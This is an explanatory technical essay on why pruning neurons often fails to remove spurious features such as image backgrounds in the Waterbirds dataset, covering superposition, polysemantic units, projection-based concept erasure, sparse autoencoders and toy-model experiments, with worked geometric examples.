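# Why pruning neurons often fails to remove a spurious feature cleanly: polysemantic units and superposition

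## Spurious features, units and directions

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but that the designers do not want the classifier to use. A core feature is a predictive property that they do want it to use. Classifiers have recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image and wolves by the snow behind them, and a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Delzer and Bender (2026) collect these cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and point out that different research communities study the same failure under different names, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

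One possible repair is to prune the network by switching off the neurons that respond to the spurious feature. This would work perfectly if each neuron carried a single feature, but many carry several. A neuron that responds to the background of a photograph may also respond to the shape of a beak, so switching it off also removes some of the useful signal. Many other neurons may respond to the background too, so some of the spurious signal remains. The size of both problems depends on how the network arranges features within its layers.

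### A classifier that looks at the water

Take a network that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for this task, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Label and background together form four groups of very unequal size:

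| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%, but would fail on every image in the two small groups. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handles worst, would therefore be 0% despite the high average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, it averaged 97.3% on test images and scored 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of that data, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

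Another reason routine testing will usually miss the problem, as Delzer and Bender stress, is that the validation data tend to contain the same correlation as the training data. The Waterbirds test set avoids this by placing each kind of bird equally often on land and on water.

A network that relies on the background may still have learned a good deal about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on data with the usual 95% correlation and then tested it on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the ordinary test images to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network had learned the core feature, but the background interfered with its use. Removing the background signal is therefore attractive, because the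 network should have enough left to classify the birds.

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, one of two other datasets that recur in the experiments. It contains celebrity photographs with more than eight million attribute labels. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious feature. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 94.8% accuracy, but only 41.1% on its worst group.

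The other dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), contains 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, with gender inferred from pronouns. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gender gaps in a classifier's accuracy but did not close them, so removing obvious cues from the input is not enough. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a more extreme version with only professors and nurses, in which gender predicts profession perfectly during training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses the same two professions.

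### Units, directions and privileged bases

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, its activation vector h. A unit, usually called a neuron, is one coordinate of that vector, h_i. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the natural unit is a channel, the output of one filter at all positions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which prunes a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, uses "neuron" in this sense.

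A feature need not coincide with a unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. If the features of an input have values f_1, f_2 and so on, and the layer represents them along the directions w_1, w_2 and so on, then

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + …

In the waterbird network, let s be the direction h moves when the background changes from land to water, and let c be the direction h moves when the bird changes from a landbird to a waterbird. A unit that responds only to the background is a special case in which s lies along one coordinate axis and no other feature has a component along that axis.

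It makes sense to think of features as directions because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step. Some concepts do not fit this description. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes language models that represent days of the week and months around a circle in a plane, although researchers dispute whether each circle is a single feature.

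Whether single units are worth studying depends on whether the coordinate axes are special. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. Many layers apply a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately. Rotating the activation vector just before this step changes what the network computes, so the axes matter just after it. This somewhat favors features that line up with those axes, but training may still not align them.

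The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to through linear maps. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every map to compensate would change the coordinates but not the function the model computes. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful.

In practice, trained transformers do have some special axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They ruled out the normalisation step, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up,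 *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a small model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, and the special axes disappeared. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a simpler setting. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size but did not change the result of gradient descent. If a coordinate stands out only because of the optimiser, that is little reason to expect it to represent a concept. This matters for later comparisons because some papers also prune "neurons" in the residual stream. Marks and colleagues, for instance, call any coordinate a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it.

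### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars, an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024). In superposition, a network stores features along overlapping directions, typically because there are more features than dimensions, and can still read them back. Researchers often use superposition to explain polysemantic units, but the two terms describe different things, as a layer of two units can show.

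Suppose the layer stores the background along s = (1, 1)/√2 and the bird along c = (1, −1)/√2. Both units change when either the background or the bird changes, so both are polysemantic. But because s and c are at right angles, rotating the axes by 45° gives each feature its own coordinate again without losing information. The layer has two features in two dimensions and no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this kind of rotation to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while the overlap between feature directions, measured by their dot product, stays the same when the axes are rotated.

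Three features can also share the same two dimensions, along directions of length 1 spaced 120° apart. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with positive value t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two false readings to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features are present in equal strength, their contributions cancel and the layer looks as it does when none is present. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together. Layers with many units can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

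If a layer has only rotated its features off the axes, removing the right direction will take out the background and leave the bird untouched, even though removing any single unit would not. With superposition, such a direction may not exist, because the background's direction may overlap with directions that carry useful information. It is hard to tell which is the case in a trained network. Polysemantic units can also arise because noise in training encourages redundancy, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

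### Three ways to take a feature out

Unit pruning fixes one coordinate at a constant and leaves the others alone. Zero ablation sets the unit to zero and mean ablation sets it to its average m_i over a dataset:

h′_i = 0, or h′_i = m_i.

Projection removes whatever part of the activation vector lies along a chosen direction s of length 1:

h′ = h − (s·h)s.

The dot product s·h measures how far h extends along s, and the formula subtracts that much, so s·h′ is zero for every input. Zero ablation of a unit is the same operation with s set to that unit's axis, whereas projection can use any direction.

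But s has to be found first. A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of s from examples with and without a named concept, here photographs with and without water. One can train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights, or fit a direction to the way the activations vary with the concept. The two methods can give very different results. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added a green box to synthetic bird images and compared each estimate with the change the box caused in a ResNet-18's activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the fitted direction scored 0.82 and the classifier weights scored 0.10.

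*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a common variant, P-ClArC, which sets the component along s to its average among examples without the spurious feature instead of to zero, much as mean ablation does for a unit. Bareeva and colleagues state that the method assumes every other concept lies at right angles to s.

Subtraction of a dictionary feature uses a direction d that comes with its own measure of how active it is on the input x:

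h′ = h − a(x)d.

Both a(x) and d come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that someone trains on the activations of the first. It works in two steps. An encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which yields a long list of coefficients. A decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a constant vector b:

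h = a_1(x)d_1 + a_2(x)d_2 + … + b + ε(x),

where ε(x) is the error of the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error together with a penalty on the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The dictionary is much larger than the layer. Marks and colleagues use 64 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so that features in superposition can each have an entry of their own. Nobody labels the entries in advance; a person or a program has to inspect them afterwards and decide which ones track gender, say. Nor does training guarantee that an entry matches a feature the network itself uses.

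When the spurious feature is absent from an input, projection still subtracts s·h, including any part that comes from other features overlapping with s. Dictionary subtraction instead leaves h unchanged whenever the encoder gives a(x) = 0. It therefore depends on the encoder detecting the feature when it is present and giving zero when it is absent.

### Residue and collateral loss

Removal can fail by leaving a residue, meaning part of the spurious feature. In the waterbird network, the residue is any information about the background that later layers can still extract from h′. After unit pruning, it may remain in the surviving units. After projection, it may lie along the difference between the estimated direction and the true one. With a sparse autoencoder, some of it may be in the error term, which subtracting dictionary features does not change. That term accounted for 1 to 15% of the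 variance in the activations that Marks and colleagues studied.

Removing a spurious feature can also destroy part of the legitimate features, and that part is called collateral loss. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise horses by the hurdles they jump. Hurdles are striped, so suppressing the hurdle direction also weakens the representation of stripes, which the network needs to tell a zebra from a horse.

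Worst-group accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures. A classifier may mislabel a waterbird on land because it still relies on the background or because it can no longer recognize the bird. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy on images where bird and background agree, to check whether a correction harms cases the classifier already got right. A drop in this accuracy is still ambiguous, because the background was helping the classifier on those images. For the biographies, Marks and colleagues measure how often the classifier's output matches gender, as well as profession, on balanced test data. A classifier that did not use gender would match it about half the time.

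## What the geometry implies about pruning units and removing directions

If a layer represents each feature along a fixed, known direction, simple geometry predicts how much of a spurious feature remains after a removal and how much other features lose. Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, but the idealised case is still useful because it separates the problems caused by removing whole units instead of feature directions from those caused by overlap between features. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

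### Pruning is projection along an axis

Zero-ablating a unit projects activations along that unit's axis, and pruning several units does this for each of their axes. Mean ablation applies the same projection and then adds a constant vector to every activation, so it erases the same differences between inputs as zero ablation.

Let s be the background direction and c the bird direction, each of length 1, so that the squared entries of each add up to 1. Pruning a set P of units deletes the entries that s and c have in P and keeps the others. The residue is the squared length of what survives of s, and the collateral loss is the squared length of what disappears from c:

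residue = sum of s_j² over the units outside P

collateral loss = sum of c_j² over the units in P

Projecting out any direction u of length 1 leaves 1 − (u·s)² of the squared length of s and removes (u·c)² of the squared length of c. Squared lengths are convenient because the shares of different units add up to 100%, but they can make what remains look small. When 36% of the squared length of s remains, a change of background still moves the activation vector 60% as far as before.

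The pruning formulas don't depend on the signs of the entries, but the overlap s·c does, because it is the sum of the products s_j c_j, and positive and negative products can cancel. Two directions can therefore be at right angles even when both have large entries in the same units.

### An example with four units

Take a layer of four units with

s = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and c = (0.4, −0.8, −0.2, 0.4).

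The products of their entries are 0.32, −0.32, −0.08 and 0.08, which add up to zero, so the directions are at right angles.

| What is removed | Background left (residue) | Bird lost (collateral loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 36% | 16% |
| Units 1 and 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Units 1 and 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Units 1, 2 and 3 | 4% | 84% |
| The direction s | 0% | 0% |

Units 2 and 3 each carry 16% of the background, so ranking units by their response to the background would not distinguish them. But unit 2 carries 64% of the bird and unit 3 only 4%, so choosing which units to prune requires looking at the core feature as well as the spurious one. Even then, removing the whole background requires pruning all four units, which also removes the whole bird.

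### What the classifier's weights change

The residue measures how much of the background remains in the layer, not how much it affects the prediction. A linear classifier computes w·h plus a constant, where w is its weight vector, so the background shifts its score by w·s. After pruning, the shift is the sum of w_j s_j over the remaining units.

Suppose the classifier uses bird and background equally, with w = c + s = (1.2, −0.4, 0.2, 0.6). Before pruning, each feature shifts the score by 1. Pruning unit 1 cuts the background's effect to 0.04, far less than you would expect from a residue of 36%, because the contributions of the other three units (−0.16, 0.08 and 0.12) nearly cancel. The bird's effect falls to 0.52. Pruning unit 2 as well leaves less of the background in the layer, but it removes the negative contribution and so raises the background's effect fivefold, to 0.20. The bird's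 effect falls to 0.20.

Pruning can even introduce a dependence on the background. In the intact layer, a classifier with w = c does not respond to the background. After pruning unit 1, the background shifts the classifier's score by −0.32, because the products that used to cancel no longer do.

These effects hold for fixed weights. A new classifier trained on the pruned layer can use any remaining spurious signal, but it can also recover more of the core feature. With only these two features and no noise, it could still detect the bird perfectly after unit 1 is removed, because the surviving parts of s and c point in different directions. Collateral loss weakens the bird signal, which matters when noise or other features interfere with it.

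Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two projections that send the same directions to zero lead to the same predictions if someone then refits a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. This holds even if the projections change the rest of the activation vector in different ways. With such a penalty, or with the old weights, the predictions will usually differ. The choice between such projections therefore matters most when the rest of the network is left unchanged.

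### How many units carry a feature

Pruning works best when a feature sits in a few units. One way to express this is an effective number of units,

N = 1 / (sum of s_j⁴).

If s has equal shares in k units and none elsewhere, each share s_j² is 1/k and N is k. If the shares are unequal, N is between 1 and k. In the four-unit example, the fourth powers of the entries of s add up to 0.4624, so N is about 2.2, although all four units respond to the background.

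This quantity is called the participation ratio. Physicists use its reciprocal to distinguish a state spread over a whole system from one concentrated on a few sites, as *Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) applies the same formula to the frequencies a small network represents and calls it a softer count, since it gives more weight to frequencies with more power.

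The effective number N also limits how much of a feature pruning can remove. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shares of any k units add up to at most √(k/N), so removing a share r of the feature requires pruning at least r²N units. For a feature with an effective number of 100, removing 90% requires pruning at least 81 units.

How much pruning those units damages the core feature depends on how much of that feature they carry. If the choice of units is unrelated to where the core feature lies, pruning k of the n units in a layer removes k/n of the feature on average. Pruning two of 2,000 units would then remove only 0.1% of the bird feature. So polysemantic units do not by themselves make pruning harmful. Pruning does serious harm when removing the background feature requires pruning many units, or when the few units that carry the background also carry much of the bird feature.

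### When the two directions overlap

Projection left c unchanged in the example because s and c were at right angles. If the third entry of c is +0.2 instead of −0.2, the overlap s·c becomes 0.16. The squared entries stay the same, so the pruning rows of the table do not change. Projecting out s now turns c into c − 0.16s, which removes 0.16², or 2.6%, of the bird feature's squared length. That is still much less than the 16% lost by pruning unit 1, and projection leaves none of s behind.

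An oblique projection can avoid even this loss. It measures h along another vector q instead of s, and subtracts (q·h)s. If q·s = 1 and q·c = 0, it removes s completely and leaves c unchanged. Here q = (s − 0.16c)/0.9744 satisfies both conditions.

Two methods choose such a projection from data. *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest average change to the activations that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept. The result is generally an oblique projection because it depends on how the activations vary in different directions. SPLICE, by Holstege and colleagues, also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. This protects the information a linear classifier needs for the task, but someone has to specify the task in advance, and features that nobody has named get no such protection.

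### Subtracting a coefficient instead

If the dictionary contains the direction s, dictionary subtraction removes a(x)s, where a(x) is a coefficient computed by the encoder. With the overlapping version of c, an image with both features at strength 1 has h = c + s. Subtracting s with the correct coefficient of 1 leaves c intact. Projection subtracts 1.16s, because the bird feature adds 0.16 to the measurement along s, and leaves c − 0.16s. On an image where only the bird feature is active, projection still subtracts 0.16s, while dictionary subtraction with the correct coefficient of zero changes nothing.

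Subtraction keeps this advantage only if the coefficient is accurate enough. With a coefficient a in place of 1, subtraction leaves c + (1 − a)s, which is closer to c than the result of projection only if a lies between 0.84 and 1.16. An encoder that returned s·h as the coefficient would give the same result as projection.

An encoder can do better by subtracting 0.16 from s·h and then applying a ReLU. It returns 1 for c + s and 0 for c, both correct. But for the background without the bird, it returns 0.84 instead of 1, so removal leaves 0.16s behind. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in toy models, where a negative bias suppresses small false readings but also shrinks the true ones. Real dictionaries make other errors, such as missing a feature.

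A test for residue can also give different results after subtraction and projection. Perfect subtraction leaves h equal to c, which still measures 0.16 along s. If most waterbirds in the data appear on water, that measurement helps predict the background, even though the background no longer affects h. Projection makes the measurement zero on every image, but it does so by changing the bird's contribution to h.

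Papers use "feature ablation" for two operations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts each chosen dictionary feature's coefficient times its direction. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, use projection, which removes the activation's whole component along the feature's direction. Results from projection provide little evidence about whether the encoder's coefficients are accurate.

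### More features than dimensions

With one spurious and one core feature, an oblique projection solves the problem. A layer that holds more features than it has dimensions is harder, because its directions cannot all be at right angles. Let there be d features in m dimensions, with d greater than m and directions w_1, …, w_d of length 1. The squared overlaps between different features then have a minimum total:

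sum of (w_i·w_j)² over all i ≠ j ≥ d(d − m)/m.

The proof uses the d-by-d matrix of dot products w_i·w_j. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues add up to d. The directions span at most m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is therefore at least d²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared matrix entries. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, d, gives the bound.

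There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs of different features, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average. This gives the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974:

largest |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this lower limit on the worst pair's overlap approaches √(1/m) as the number of features grows, where m is the layer's width. With many features, the limit therefore depends mostly on width. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, it is about 0.041. Projecting out one feature removes only 0.17% of the squared length of another feature with that overlap, but the projection can affect all 4,095 other features.

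### The total cost of removing a dimension

The total-overlap bound holds with equality when the directions form a tight frame, meaning that they cover all dimensions evenly. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, prove that this is the only case of equality and that the sum of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ is then d/m times the identity matrix. So for every direction u of length 1,

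sum of (u·w_i)² over all features = d/m.

Each term on the left is the share that feature i loses when we remove u. In a tight frame, the losses across all features add up to d/m whichever single dimension we remove. The choice of direction affects only how much of that total comes from the target feature.

The earlier example's three directions, 120° apart, form a tight frame with d/m = 1.5. If the target feature lies along the axis of unit 2, at (0, 1), then pruning unit 2 removes all of the target's squared length and a quarter of that of each of the other two features, for a total of 1.5. Pruning unit 1 removes the same total, but it removes none of the target and three quarters of each of the others.

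For a wider case, let 4,096 features form a tight frame in a layer of 512 units. Removing any one dimension costs 8 in total, in units where 1 means the loss of a whole feature:

| Operation | Total loss | Loss of the target | Loss of the other 4,095 features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the target's own direction | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Prune one unit | 8 | 1/512 on average | almost 8 |

Each unit carries 1/512 of the target on average, because the target's squared entries over the 512 units add up to 1, but a particular unit may carry much more. If the target points in a random direction and someone prunes the units that carry the most of it, removing half of the target takes about 64 units, an eighth of the layer. This also removes an eighth of the total squared length of all the features. Removing 90% of the target takes about 228 units, whereas projection removes all of it and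 only one of the layer's 512 dimensions.

An oblique projection cannot reduce this loss. It removes (q·w_i)² from each feature, for a total of d/m times the squared length of q. Since q·s = 1, the length of q is at least 1. The method can protect a chosen core feature, but the remaining features together lose at least as much as before.

Elhage and colleagues use a closely related quantity, a feature's dimensionality, to measure how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. For a direction of length 1, the dimensionality is 1 divided by the total loss from projecting that direction out. Two features stored in exactly opposite directions, with no other features overlapping them, each have a dimensionality of 1/2. The total loss is 2 because projecting out one feature also removes the other completely. Subtracting a coefficient could avoid this if the two features never occur together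 and the encoder can tell them apart by their sign.

In most codes, the total loss can differ depending on which direction is removed. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study the frame operator F, which is the sum of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ for a general set of directions. The total loss from removing a direction u is u·Fu. In their illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120° apart in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. Removing any direction within the plane causes a total loss of 1.5 across the hand-game features and leaves the coin features intact. Removing the third axis causes a total loss of 2 and destroys both coin features.

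Pruning some units in an uneven code therefore causes less loss than pruning others. But if all the directions have length 1, the losses from pruning each of the m units separately always add up to d, so the average is still d/m. Ivanov and colleagues prove that a toy network that uses its full capacity divides its features into groups like these, each a tight frame in its own subspace. However, they have verified full use of capacity only in toy networks.

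The total loss counts every feature equally, whether or not the classifier needs it, and few features may be active on any one image. A total of 8 is therefore not necessarily eight times as harmful as losing one core feature. Suppose ten features besides the target are active at strength 1 and each overlaps with it by 0.041, positively or negatively. Together they change the measurement along the target's direction by at most 0.41, and typically by about 0.13 if the signs are random. Later layers may tolerate a disturbance of that size. They are less likely to tolerate losing 80% of the bird feature, as in the four-unit example, even though the total loss there is smaller.

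### When the direction is only an estimate

Projection loses much of its advantage if the estimated direction is poor. Pruning a unit can be seen as projection with a crude estimate. In the four-unit example, the axis of unit 1 has a dot product of 0.8 with s, so pruning that unit leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of s. Bareeva and colleagues compared two estimates against the true change in activations. The better one scored 0.82, and a direction with that dot product would leave 33%. The other scored 0.10, which would leave 99%.

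A correlation between bird and background causes a more systematic error. Suppose half the images show waterbirds, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, and each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. A simple way to estimate the background direction is to subtract the average activation on land from the average on water. Since 95% of the images with water contain a waterbird, compared with 5% of those with land, the difference is s + 0.9c, where s is the background direction and c is the bird direction. If s and c are at right angles, projecting out this mixture leaves 45% of the background signal and removes 45% of the bird signal.

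The removal would still meet one strict standard: no linear classifier could detect the background better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that a concept meets this standard exactly when the average activation is the same with and without it. Projecting out s + 0.9c makes the two averages equal. Some of the background's effect remains, but in this dataset the remaining effect of the bird cancels it on average. On images that pair birds and backgrounds equally often, the effects no longer cancel, and a linear classifier can detect the background again.

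Estimating the difference separately for waterbirds and landbirds would give s, but it requires some images of each kind of bird on its unusual background. SPLICE still needs such images, because it assumes that the concept and the task label do not covary with the activations along the same direction. With a perfect correlation, as in the training biographies of professors and nurses, the difference between the two averages is s + c for both the concept and the label, so the data give no way to separate them.

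## Small trained networks with known features

Researchers can't list all the features that a layer of a trained bird classifier represents, so they can't directly check what a pruned unit carried. Instead, they build data out of features they choose and train a small network on it. They can then see from the weights which units represent each feature.

### Rare features and shared units

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks inputs x made of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

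h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of biases. Training minimised the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance I_i that the experimenters set:

loss = sum of I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

Storing one more feature reduces the error on that feature but, once the m dimensions are full, disturbs the readings of the others. Without the final ReLU, this disturbance always outweighs the gain, and the network stores only the m most important features. The ReLU removes negative false readings, so the gain can outweigh the disturbance if the features are rare enough. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.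 Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

This network has no privileged basis, because rotating W leaves its output unchanged. To study units, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too, giving h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five units, and made each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each network they reported, they trained 1,000 and kept the one with the lowest loss.

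| How often each feature is active | Units with one feature | Units with several | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

When features are common, pruning a unit removes only one feature. As features become rarer, the less important ones start to share units, and then the rest do too.

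This is mildly encouraging for pruning spurious features. Water appears in about a quarter of the Waterbirds training images and is very useful for predicting the label. If water were a single feature, the toy results suggest it might get its own unit. But a photographed background probably consists of many rarer features, such as waves, reeds and wet sand, and rare features are the ones that share units.

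### Pruning the ten-feature code

In the last row of the table, each feature occupies a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so every feature can have a different pair. Elhage and colleagues did not prune these networks, but the effect of pruning is easy to work out if both units in a pair carry the feature equally.

If the target is the feature in units 1 and 2, pruning both units erases it. Pruning also removes half the squared length of each of the six other features that use one of those units. The three features in units 3 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5 are unchanged.

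| What is removed | Target lost | Lost by the six features that share one unit with it | Lost by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 50% | 50% for three of them, 0% for the rest | 0% |
| Units 1 and 2 | 100% | 50% each | 0% |
| The target's direction | 100% | 25% each | 0% |

The damage to the six features is worse than "half" suggests, because pruning leaves them in three pairs, and the two features in each pair are indistinguishable. The feature in units 1 and 3 and the feature in units 2 and 3 both survive only in unit 3. The layer produces the same pattern whichever of them is active, so no later layer can tell them apart, even after retraining. The same thing happens in units 4 and 5.

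Projection also removes part of the six other features that share a unit with the target, because each has a dot product of 1/2 with it. But what remains of them still points in six different directions. Counting the target, projection removes 2.5 features' worth of squared length, compared with 4 for pruning both units.

### Networks that compute something

The hidden ReLU in this experiment is somewhat artificial, because the task is only to copy the input and a network with hidden biases will shift its units into the range where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to output the absolute value of each feature, which it cannot do without the ReLU. It had 100 features and 40 units. When features were active on 30% of inputs, every unit carried a single feature. At 10% a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were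 highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels, the units for the most important features still tended to carry only one feature each.

Many units in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from the main feature, so someone who chose units to prune by looking at the images that activate them most could mistake a shared unit for one that detects only the background.

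Some units also corrected errors introduced by others, so pruning can create false signals as well as destroy real ones. In the paper's illustration, one unit takes in two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and passes them to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, the unit's activation is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive 0. Another unit pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets it to zero. Pruning that other unit would leave the first feature intact but make the second appear whenever the first does.

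*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a larger code of this kind, in which 50 units were trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. Shi and colleagues report that each feature used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's units switched the strongest output to the second feature in every pair tested, which showed that the network relied on this code. The result depended on training against the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors heavily. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest.

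If each feature had six units chosen at random, pruning all six units of one feature would affect about 55 of the other 99 features. Those 55 would lose about a fifth of their squared length on average. Each affected feature would be damaged less than in the five-unit code, but many more features would be affected.

### Features that occur together

Those experiments used independent features, whereas a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together, though their values varied independently. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up at right angles, which makes sense because features that are often active together can interfere with each other most often. Features that were never active together pointed in opposite directions.

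With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, right angles were no longer possible for every pair, and the features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. When features were active more often, pairs began to merge, so that the layer stored the sum of the two features and lost the difference between them. No pair had merged when features were active on up to 5% of inputs, and all three had merged by about 25%.

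The effect of projecting out a feature depends on the angles between it and the other features. Features at right angles to it are unaffected. Neighbours in a regular hexagon are 60° apart, so projecting one out removes a quarter of the other's squared length. If two features have merged into a single direction, removing one removes both.

### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. They took 10,000 frequent words from Wikipedia articles and recorded which appeared in each passage. Each word is a feature with value 0 or 1, so the features are known, but their correlations come from ordinary writing.

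Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature i is

|w_i|² x_i + sum over j ≠ i of (w_i·w_j) x_j.

The first term comes from the feature itself and the second from its overlap with other features. If features are independent, the second term is noise. But a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so a positive overlap between the two raises the reading for "Christmas" when it should be high. If all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel, which prevents a false reading for "Christmas".

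The clearest case involves "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network explained more than half of the variance for these words in real passages, but almost none when it received any of them alone. The surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", so the network was recognising the word largely from its context.

Words with related meanings clustered mostly when the layer was narrow or when training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues found distinct clusters in a layer of 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when they added weight decay. Weight decay favors storing only the main patterns in the data because this takes smaller weights. To store d features separately and filter out the interference, the network needs directions of length about 1, with a total squared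 length of about d. If it stores only the m main patterns, the total is m.

In the 2022 experiments, features overlapped when the network had too few dimensions to keep them separate, and the overlap caused interference. In the text experiments, the overlap also provided useful information. Much of the difference comes from the data. Elhage and colleagues' paired features were active together, but the value of one did not help predict the value of the other, so combining them always lost information. Words in a passage follow a smaller number of broad patterns, such as topic and season, and a few dimensions can capture much of their variation. Both mechanisms can also operate in the same network. In one with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

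None of these networks was a classifier with a spurious feature, so applying the results to one is an inference. In Waterbirds, water and waterbirds usually appear together. If a layer has plenty of dimensions for its features, the 2022 results suggest that training may still keep the two features at right angles. If it has too few, or if training uses weight decay, both sets of experiments suggest that water may overlap with the features of waterbirds more than chance would predict. They may also overlap because a classifier only has to predict the label, and both features point to the same one.

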